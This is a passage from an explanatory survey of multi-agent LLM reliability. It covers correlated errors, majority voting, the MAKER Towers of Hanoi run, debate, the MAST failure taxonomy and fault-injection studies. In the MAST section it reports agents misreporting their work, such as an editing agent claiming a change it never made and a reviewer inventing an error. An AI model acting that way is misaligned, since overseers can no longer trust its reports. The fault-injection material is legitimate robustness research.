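| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

With five programs from a single model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the model is the most useful of the three remedies, but it still misses more than half of the possible improvement. Five votes raised the overall proportion of problems solved from 88% to 91%. The best pair of models solved 97%, less than the 98% its stronger member solved alone. The overlap was also greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use voting against rare failures.

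Unlike the multiple-choice studies, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones had in common. They tested only twelve models, none among the largest, and the task was writing code rather than choosing among fixed options. Whether more capable models will work better together probably depends on the task.

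Kohli's results are less encouraging about mixing models. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped.

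Another remedy is to give the copies different evidence, which Downer calls *functional diversity* in engineering. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and a fault in one signal need not affect the others. In the transport example, one subagent could look up the Prague fare on the operator's website, another in a recent news report and a third in the city's published price list. An outdated page would then mislead one copy instead of all three. Unlike rewording a prompt, this changes which copies receive the bad input.

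The separation is rarely complete. Downer points out that moisture or violent shaking can disable instruments that measure different things. Similarly, a news report may have copied its figure from the outdated page. The experiments with judges and programs did not test the remedy, because every judge read the same sentences and every programmer worked from the same specification.

### When the vote counter makes a mistake

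So far we have assumed, as Eckhardt and Lee did, that the votes are counted without error. Downer traces majority voting in machines to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann recognised that the component that compares the results can fail too.

Suppose that the copies' majority is wrong with probability *v*, and that a single model reads the votes and reports the opposite of the right verdict with probability η, independently of how the vote went. The whole then fails with probability

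*v*(1 − η) + (1 − *v*)η = η + (1 − 2η)*v*.

If the orchestrator misreads the vote count with probability η, and η is below one half, the system's failure rate cannot fall below η. The single vote among nine copies cut a 1% failure rate to about 1 in 80 million. If the orchestrator misreads the count once in a thousand times, the system fails about once in a thousand times, which is a tenfold improvement instead of one of about 800,000-fold.

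Adding a second counter does not solve the problem, because something then has to settle disagreements between the counters. Downer describes the same regress in aircraft, where engineers can only hope to keep the part that manages the backups simpler than the backups.

A model that judges the answers may also fail on the same inputs as the copies. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others, each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An orchestrator built on the same model as its subagents is therefore likely to have a high η on the inputs where most of them are wrong, and it will rarely choose the correct answer when only a minority of them give it.

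The error rate of the vote-counting step, η, is negligible when a few lines of ordinary code can count matching answers, such as fares or single moves. If a model has to judge paragraphs of advice instead, its error rate limits the reliability of the whole system.

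## Voting on small steps with one right answer

The strongest evidence that voting can make failures rare comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Single language models that write out the whole solution do well with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

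The puzzle suits voting because the failures on it look random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a version with shuffled disk labels. Accuracy fell with length as it would if small random errors were accumulating, with no sign that the models' reasoning had broken down.

### One move per agent

MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning. Each agent makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next agent's prompt.

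At least three agents answer each step, and an ordinary program counts the votes. Two replies match only if they give exactly the same move and new position. The program accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other, a rule that Meyerson and colleagues call *first-to-ahead-by-k*. With *k* = 3, the step is settled if the first three replies match. If they split two to one, the program queries more agents until one answer leads by three, so only steps where agents disagree need extra replies.

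Before counting, the program also discards any reply longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and any reply in the wrong format, including one whose new position does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

### Why a lead of three is enough

Suppose an agent fails at a step with probability θ and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer's lead starts at zero. Each vote raises it by one with probability 1 − θ or lowers it by one with probability θ, and voting stops when the lead reaches *k* or −*k*. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke.

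Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is (1 − θ)^(*w* + *k*) θ^*w*. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse. The wrong answer wins this mirror sequence, whose probability is θ^(*w* + *k*) (1 − θ)^*w*. The first sequence is ((1 − θ)/θ)^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the same ratio holds between the total chances of winning and losing. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability

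1 / (1 + (θ/(1 − θ))^*k*),

and all *s* steps of a task succeed with probability

(1 + (θ/(1 − θ))^*k*)^(−*s*).

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports a measured error rate of 0.0022 per step for GPT-4.1 mini, or about one error in 450 steps. The table applies the formula to that rate.

| Required lead *k* | Expected wrong steps in the whole task | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
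| 1 | 2,307 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the failure rate by about 450, so a task 450 times as long needs only one more. In general, the lead needed to finish with probability *t* is approximately

*k* ≈ (ln *s* − ln ln(1/*t*)) / ln((1 − θ)/θ),

rounded up, which grows with the logarithm of *s*. For the 95% chance that Meyerson and colleagues aimed for, it comes to 2.75, hence *k* = 3. In the legend attached to the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes about 18 quintillion moves. On the same assumptions, *k* = 8 would give them a 99% chance of a perfect run.

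The method depends on splitting the task into very small steps. At the measured error rate, an agent asked for 1,000 moves at once would get them all right only 11% of the time, and the program would have to collect many replies before enough matched. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. When each agent makes one move, the task needs a little over three valid replies per step, or about 3.2 million in total, at a projected cost of $3,500. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with a slightly lower error rate, would have cost a projected $9,400.

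The full run had no errors. The first few votes settled nearly all steps, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third vote. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to reach three votes would also have worked.

### Errors that the copies shared

Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. But the sample could have missed steps that the model always got wrong. If one step in ten thousand were like this, the sample would have missed all such steps 37% of the time, yet the full puzzle would have contained about a hundred of them, and any one would have made the run fail.

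The run itself is better evidence, because the right answer won every vote. At a step with θ = 0.6 where the wrong replies all gave the same answer, the right answer would win a lead-by-three vote only 23% of the time. It would win at both of two such steps only 5% of the time, so the run can have had few such steps, if any.

Step 10,241 did come close, taking 18 votes as two wrong answers competed against the right one. In the sample replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, both wrong answers start from the same mistake. The agent reads the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, takes disk 14 for the top one when it is disk 2, and moves disk 13 onto it. Disk 13 then appears at the start of the list in one reply and at the end in the other, so the program counted them as different answers and the votes for the same mistake were split.

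Discarding suspicious replies is meant to deal with such steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that dropping them hardly changed the average error rate, but strict discarding reduced the number of steps where the first two replies were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the program accepted long replies and repaired faulty formats.

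Discarding overlong or malformed replies can succeed where extra votes cannot. In a made-up example, 60% of replies at some step are wrong, three quarters of the wrong ones are overlong or malformed, and all the right ones look normal. Discarding the overlong and malformed replies leaves 15 wrong replies for every 40 right ones, so θ falls from 60% to 27% and voting starts to help. If the wrong replies are short and well-formed, as in the samples from step 10,241, discarding changes nothing.

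### What the puzzle supplied

The puzzle setup provided much of what Christiano's proposal has to assume. Under the given strategy, each position has exactly one correct next move, so agents that work properly agree without discussion, and none has to recognise a good answer that differs from its own. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves. The state of the whole task also fits into a list of 20 numbers, so an agent doesn't need to know the earlier moves.

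Agents still had to copy that list correctly a million times, which MAKER achieved by having them vote on the new position as well as the move. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) suggests what can happen without a vote on the copied values. In that study, a model computed MD5, a standard function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 dependent steps. Groups of three copies voted on each piece of arithmetic, but a single model carried the intermediate values from one step to the next. When a run failed, it was overwhelmingly because this model had carried a value wrongly, and correcting all of the arithmetic did not rescue such a run.

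The system's design also helped keep θ below one half, through the choice of model and the discarding. In initial tests without discarding, GPT-4.1 nano got 36% of steps wrong and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% wrong. Voting would not have helped Llama 3.2 3B, which got every step wrong.

### A puzzle with a few hard steps

The same voting rule soon failed on a less regular puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row and must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 of each colour, this takes only 168 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again supplied the strategy, gave each agent one move, and required a lead of three votes. Their system, using OpenAI's o4-mini, solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour and in 16% of runs with 12.

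On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero at most steps but above one half at a few, where voting selected the wrong answer. These errors usually occurred when a checker joined a long row of its own colour and the model wrote the row one checker short.

Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's discarding would catch errors the model is confident about, and they left discarding out of their comparison. Their doubt is reasonable in general, but this error looks easy to catch. MAKER's program rejected positions with missing disks, and a similar program could count the checkers. That would work because the number of checkers never changes, but someone has to know this in advance.

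Their remedy is to approach a hard step from more than one starting point. When the agents disagree, the system asks for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then uses these longer answers to vote on the disputed step. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% of those with 13. With 12, it used more than four times as many tokens as plain voting. The method only starts when agents disagree, so it can't catch an error that they all make. Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so mixing models might also help.

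### Voting compared with debate

MAKER's agents never communicate, while Christiano wanted his to talk before voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two approaches in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. In a debate, each copy sees other copies' answers and may revise its own over two to five rounds. Most versions end with a vote.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
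|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did slightly better than voting on some question sets, such as those on medicine and common sense. The worst result was in arithmetic, where Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time without debate and 67% after three rounds.

Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern by modelling each agent as a bag of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an answer, and an agent answers by drawing a ball. After seeing the other agents' answers, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each. If 60% of the balls in every bag have the right colour, then on average 60% of the added balls do too, so the expected share stays at 60% after any number of rounds, which makes the share a martingale. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time would win a majority vote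 68% of the time. Debate cannot raise the 60%, and it can make the agents' answers more alike, so that voting corrects fewer errors. This does not fully explain the drop in arithmetic, where the group fell below the 81% that a single agent scored.

The theorem assumes that agents give a wrong answer as much weight as a right one. Christiano's scheme instead assumes that good agents can tell better proposals from worse ones more often than chance. Which assumption holds for a given set of agents is an empirical question. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside Hu and colleagues' proof that debate beats voting under other conditions. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), it is enough for agents to be more confident when they are right and to give more weight to confident answers.

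Newer models may come closer to this. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate gained little over voting with Qwen2.5 3B but had a lasting gain with Qwen3 4B, and that it helped more when at least one agent started with the right answer. All of these models are small, so the comparison could differ for the models that companies now use in agent teams.

A designer could also spend the extra computation on letting one agent think longer. In the mathematical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the choice depends on whether the failures that copies share are more common than the errors a single agent still makes after unlimited thought.

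### Answers that do not match

Most work by agent teams does not produce answers that a program can compare character by character. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) extends voting on steps to business tasks such as checking invoices and sorting customer complaints. The system turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar answers, and has a model pick the best answer from the largest group. "$5M" and "5 million" then count as one vote. The system can also wrongly group different answers, for instance two invoice totals that differ by one digit.

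Patel and colleagues at the software company Lyzr report that up to 13 copies cut the error rate from 5% to 3.4 per million. That figure is hard to believe because they measured an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and with that value their own formula guarantees only a rate below roughly 4,000 per million. They concede that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate. For agents that are right 80% of the time, it calculates that typical correlations between open models would leave 21% to 90% of a single agent's errors in place, however many agents vote.

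For longer texts, a majority vote may not be possible. Choi and colleagues could not apply one directly to news summaries, so they scored the best summary from each round of debate by its overlap with a reference text. These scores hardly changed between rounds.

How to divide the task is harder still to vote on, because there are usually many reasonable ways to do it. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt with multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on the parts. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit test problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has well-known methods for splitting, and any split that works leads to the same answer.

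Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, also let a model split up the work itself, on simple tasks such as joining one letter from each word in a list. Splitting helped with long lists but not with short ones. Mistakes in a part often carried over into the merged answer, even though the researchers invited the model to correct them in the merging prompt.

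Cognizant's announcement of MAKER, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), says that the system executes a known plan and names planning as the next step. Until then, voting on the steps does not protect against a bad plan. If an orchestrator asks for student fares when the user wanted adult ones, the ranking may be wrong even if every subagent answers correctly.

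## Why teams of agents fail, and whether they fail more often than one agent

MAKER's designers supplied the plan for the Towers of Hanoi and wrote the program that counted the votes, but most agent teams have neither. In a typical team, one model acts as a programmer and another as a tester, and they talk in ordinary English until one of them says the job is finished. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the logs of such teams.

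### Fourteen kinds of failure

MAST is a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, grouped into three categories. It began with 150 *traces*, complete records of the messages and actions in a run, from five open-source systems that write programs or solve mathematical problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts each spent over 20 hours on them, noting the failures they saw and refining their categories until they found nothing new in further traces.

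Two people can read the same log and attribute a failure to different causes, so three annotators refined the definitions over three rounds. In each round they labelled five traces separately, discussed their differences and revised the wording. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 0.79 that annotators reached on two systems not used to develop the taxonomy is a better guide, because people who have just rewritten definitions together ought to agree.

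The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven systems. OpenAI's o1 model labelled all of them, and people also labelled 210. In a test against expert labels, o1 found 77% of the failures, and 83% of those it reported were real. The shares in the table therefore depend on fairly good but imperfect labels. They are shares of all recorded failures, and one run can contain several. The nine kinds listed add up to 91%.

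| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *System design* | *44.2%* | |
| Repeating a step | 15.7% | A planner repairing a plotting library writes out the same analysis of the bug twice, word for word |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | An assistant explains that a problem lacks the numbers needed to solve it, and its partner keeps telling it to continue |
| Disobeying the task | 11.8% | A user asks for a word game without a fixed list of words, and the team writes one with a fixed list |
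| *Misalignment between agents* | *32.4%* | |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | An agent works out how to fix a bug, then reports only where the code is |
| Drifting from the task | 7.4% | A team correctly finds that John spent $4,500 on goats and cows, then answers with the $5,500 he has left |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | A music agent asks for an access token, and its supervisor looks up passwords instead |
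| *Verification* | *23.5%* | |
| Checking wrongly | 9.1% | Tests for a chess program leave out the limits on how pieces other than pawns may move |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | A team puts $20 for fish on a shopping bill because the problem mentions 20 fish |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | An editing agent reports a change to a program that it never made |

The teams failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, depending on the system. Each system had its own tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Most of the runs also used GPT-4o or other models from the same period, which are now well out of date. Teams using newer models may still fail in the same ways, even if the rates have changed.

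### Which premises the failures threaten

Reliability amplification assumes that each copy usually does well on whatever input it receives. A flaw in a team's design threatens this assumption because every copy of the team shares the flaw. The word game came from ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company with a chief executive, programmers and testers. ChatDev used a fixed word list even after the researchers had explicitly ruled one out. If the cause lies in how ChatDev interprets requests, as Cemri and colleagues believe, three ChatDev teams would probably produce three games with the same fault, and a vote among them would approve it. A repeated step could instead be due to chance in a single run, and the labels alone don't show which failures are shared and which are random.

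Christiano's proposal also requires agents to share a plan well enough for any surviving agent to continue it. Misalignment between agents can prevent this. In the bug repair from the table, the Navigator agent worked out a fix in its private reasoning, but sent the Planner only the name of the file and some code. The Planner then began looking for a fix itself. If the Navigator had failed at that point, its solution would have been lost, even though no agent had made a mistake about the program. Cemri and colleagues think such agents poorly understand what other agents need to know. They doubt that standard message formats will help much, because these agents already used the same framework and the same language.

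Passing on all the information may not be enough either. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a benchmark called *Silo-Bench*, on which agents exchanged the right information but failed to combine it into correct answers. Perfect communication would not prevent this kind of aggregation failure.

Verification failures affect *q*, the probability that a bad proposal wins when only one agent in three is bad. In one trace, an agent is asked how long a painter needs for 7 remaining rooms at 7 hours each, and it answers 14 hours. Another agent correctly answers 49. The first agent reviews this solution and confirms its steps, but then reports a calculation error that isn't there, rates its confidence at 10 out of 10, and keeps its own answer. In another trace, an agent says that its test output is only an example, but the Planner thanks it for running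 the test. A vote among reviewers like these would do little to stop a bad proposal from winning.

Runs can succeed despite poor checking. In a small comparison of successful and failed runs, wrong checks appeared in 20% of ChatDev's successes and 25% of its failures. Not knowing when to stop appeared only in failed runs, both for ChatDev and for MetaGPT, which also simulates a software company. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that some kinds of error are more likely than others to make a run fail. The evidence is thin, though, because the percentages are consistent with 30 runs per system. If so, the difference for stopping comes from two failed runs of each system.

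### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix two of the systems, first by rewriting the agents' prompts and then by changing how the agents worked together. They tested AG2, a framework for building agent teams, on 200 mathematical word problems, starting with a student agent and an assistant that could run code. The new prompt added a section on checking the answer. The new structure had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. For ChatDev, the new prompts defined the roles more clearly and let only senior agents close a discussion. The new structure sent work back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer approved it or the rounds ran out.

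| Tasks solved | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, word problems | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, word problems | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, single functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, is five more programs out of 32. With GPT-4, AG2's new structure made no significant difference, while the new prompt, which told the existing agents to check their work, added 5 points. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that a short added instruction made a single agent perform nearly as well as a team.

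Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how a team is organised and that better models alone won't remove them. Their comparison of MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both simulate software companies, supports this. With the same model and tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures, presumably because ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing. The model also matters a great deal. ChatDev drifted from its task in 76 of 100 runs with CodeLlama 7B and in 9 of 100 with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

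The taxonomy can't show that teams are less reliable than single agents, because it includes no single agents for comparison. A single agent can also repeat a step, ignore an instruction or skip a check. Only some of the labels, such as withholding information from another agent (0.85% of failures), describe failures that require a team. The rest could be caused by working in teams, or these models could have failed the same way in any setting in 2024 and 2025.

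### Faults put in on purpose

Logs also reveal little about failures too rare to appear in them, so engineers often break a system deliberately and watch what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in communication between agents, explains that this is useful because some faults are rare, depend on exact timing, or would be unsafe to provoke in live use.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems, each running on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. They changed agents' prompts, rewrote agents' outputs before they reached another agent or a tool, and sent messages repeatedly or to the wrong agent. Their robustness score is the share of the tasks a system solved without the fault that it still solves with the fault.

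MetaGPT passes a program along a line of roles, each building on the previous role's work, whereas Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge send faulty answers back for revision. The ranges in the table cover the two models.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | above 89% |
| Two conflicting roles given to one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
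| Contradictory or vague request from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent completely, followed by false information from it | 0% | 6–71% |
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | above 93% | not tested |

The judge seems to make a large difference when a plan goes wrong. If a faulty plan occurred in 1% of runs, MetaGPT with GPT-5 would lose about 0.44% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and Table-Critic would lose at most 0.11%. The 1% is an assumption, because fault-injection studies measure how much damage a fault does, not how often it occurs. Combining them with MAST would require fault rates measured on the same systems, but MAST reports only shares of labels.

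MetaGPT was writing code while Table-Critic was reading tables, so the tasks may account for part of the difference. The low scores for vague requests are even weaker evidence about teamwork, because a single agent would also have had to guess what was meant when, for example, "Sort by revenue descending" became "Organize the data appropriately". Also, each task ran once, so a task that a team solves half the time can count as solved at first and then fail even if the fault had no effect. That problem is worst for the third system, Camel, in which two agents shop online by talking to each other, because it solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks to begin with. Its score of about 67% after losing important information, compared with over 90% for MetaGPT, probably exaggerates the damage. MetaGPT does have a real advantage here, though, since its agents can look up missing facts in a shared pool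 of messages.

Jia and colleagues found that misdirected messages did almost no harm to MetaGPT because ordinary code filters out duplicates and loops before any agent reads them. This filter caught every such fault. False statements in well-formed messages were much harder to stop. When they replaced correct facts with plausible wrong ones, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. MAKER's format checks also missed errors that were correctly formatted.

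A stronger model usually helped, but it did worse when the judge was instructed to trust another agent. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept the answering agent's work without verification, then put errors into that work. With GPT-5, the system kept only 6% of its successes because the judge followed the instruction. With DeepSeek-V3, it kept 71% because the judge often checked the work despite the instruction. In the vote-counting formula, this one sentence in the prompt raised η, the error rate of the final step, to over 90% with GPT-5. A judge's failure to follow instructions is not a reliable safeguard, since a judge that ignores bad instructions may also ignore good ones. A safer design would not let the judge's prompt determine whether the work is checked, for instance by using code that always runs the check.

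### Five designs on one budget

Testing whether teams fail more often than single agents requires giving both the same tasks, tools and computing budget. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT did this on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared one agent with the four kinds of team in their classification: independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid. The teams had three working agents, plus an orchestrator where the design called for one. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

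The results varied widely from task to task. The table shows changes relative to a single agent's success rate, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
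| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third considers the effect on its operations. An orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do all this in sequence and tends to run out of steps before it has looked widely enough.

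In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one instant search and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two jobs didn't need separate agents. Those agents used up the budget and filled the conversation with messages.

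Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the relative change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%. Whether a system uses several agents is therefore, by itself, a very poor predictor of how often it will fail.

### What the factor of 17 measures

The study's best-known numbers are for error amplification, which Kim and colleagues describe in a post on Google's research blog as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. This does not mean that a team of independent agents is wrong 17 times as often as one agent, though it would be natural to read it that way.

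A single agent failed 53.4% of the time here, so a team could fail at most 1.87 times as often, even if it failed every time.

The paper defines the factor differently. It is an estimate, from the tokens in execution traces, of how much extra work results from failures of coordination. The paper calls this *trace-level* amplification and distinguishes it from *task-level* amplification, which is the team's failure rate divided by one agent's:

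(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − one agent's success rate).

The published success rates give the following results.

| Design | Success rate | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3, but their success rates give a factor in that range only for the independent design. The other teams failed about as often as one agent. The averages appear to come from the four benchmarks in the first version of the study. Including the two later benchmarks changes little, giving factors of about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for a centralised team.

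Even the 1.18 figure doesn't measure the effect of voting, because the aggregator joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them. It's hard to say how much a vote would have helped on these tasks, because an agent that fails 53% of the time probably has many inputs on which most copies of it fail.

The trace-level factor is also an odd measure of coordination. When Kim and colleagues sorted errors by type, independent agents had no coordination failures because they never coordinated. Yet they have the highest factor, so the tokens can't reflect agents misunderstanding one another's messages.

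A third measure, the rate of factual errors in the agents' work, shows much smaller differences. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than one agent. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents could check the work made 22.7% fewer on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the numbers are easy to check. An orchestrator was especially good at catching omissions, in which an agent overlooks something already established. These fell to 8.3%, from between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams gained less from checking because 12.4% of their errors came from coordination, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

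So checking does reduce mistakes, as Christiano hoped, but only by about a quarter, which leaves the error rate far above the square of the original. The trace-level amplification factor predicts success poorly. In Kim and colleagues' regression on all 260 combinations, it had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.66), though it seemed to do more harm on tasks that one agent usually solves (p = 0.02). Each design has only one amplification value, so the regression has just five values for separating the effect of amplification from that of extra turns or messages.

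### Less thinking for each agent

Centralised teams succeeded no more often than one agent, which is surprising if checking removes a quarter of the factual errors. The token budget probably explains much of this. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but teams took many more turns. One agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If the tokens were spread evenly, that is about 670, 170 and 110 tokens per turn, respectively.

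The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, which on the same budget leaves roughly 30 tokens per turn, barely enough for a sentence or two. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members. Their test of team size is less clear-cut, since teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly weak model, improved until they had seven agents.

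The budgets may be less closely matched than they sound. Centralised teams solved about as many tasks as single agents, but the paper reports only 21.5 successes per thousand tokens for the teams, compared with 67.7 for single agents. If both had used the same total number of tokens, those figures would be nearly equal. Perhaps the budget covers only reasoning, while the efficiency figures also include the messages that agents have to read. In that case, the teams used about three times as many tokens without doing any better.

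Giving a team and a single agent equal budgets is a fair test for a customer deciding how to spend money. It is harsher on the team than Christiano's test, which limits the time but not the number of copies, because these agents had to split one agent's token budget. A team of three with three times the tokens might have kept the benefit of checking and lost less of the thinking.

Extra checking may also have mattered less in these tasks than finding the information. In web research, Kim and colleagues paired a stronger and a weaker model from each of the three companies. All three pairs did better with the stronger model as subagents and the weaker one as orchestrator than the other way round. This fits the explanation, but the differences were only 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 tasks, so any one of them could be due to chance.

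### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues claim most confidently that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Above that level, a team has less room to improve on the single agent but still has the overhead of coordination. This would be a problem for reliability amplification, which is meant for agents that succeed at least 99% of the time.

The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term that represents it, one agent's success rate multiplied by a measure of team size, is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The term that Kim and colleagues cite as remaining significant shows only that systems do better on tasks that are easier for single agents. The 45% rule's fit to 94% of the cases on the two later benchmarks is better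 evidence, but each score there comes from 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that scores high by chance on 20 tasks will land above the threshold and also look better than its team.

Tests of three newer models gave mixed results. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% alone to 50% in its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These larger gains fit the idea that teams help more when a single agent does worse. But independent agents, the worst team design on average with older models, did slightly better than a single agent with both Gemini models.

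The failure rates in all of these benchmarks are much higher than the ones Christiano had in mind. A single agent's average success rate was between 32% and 63%, so most of its failures were on tasks it couldn't do, or could do only some of the time. An orchestrator that catches a quarter of the errors in that range might catch nearly all the random errors of an agent that fails 1% of the time, or it might add more errors than it removes. Even the largest benchmark used only 100 tasks per combination. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 100 more than a third of the time, and its score would then be no different from that of a team that fails 0.03% of the time and also passes them all.

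## How a mistake or a bad habit passes from agent to agent

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from token counts, which don't show how a particular mistake passes from one agent to another. Other researchers have planted an error in a team of agents and followed it from message to message.

### When a claim becomes a premise

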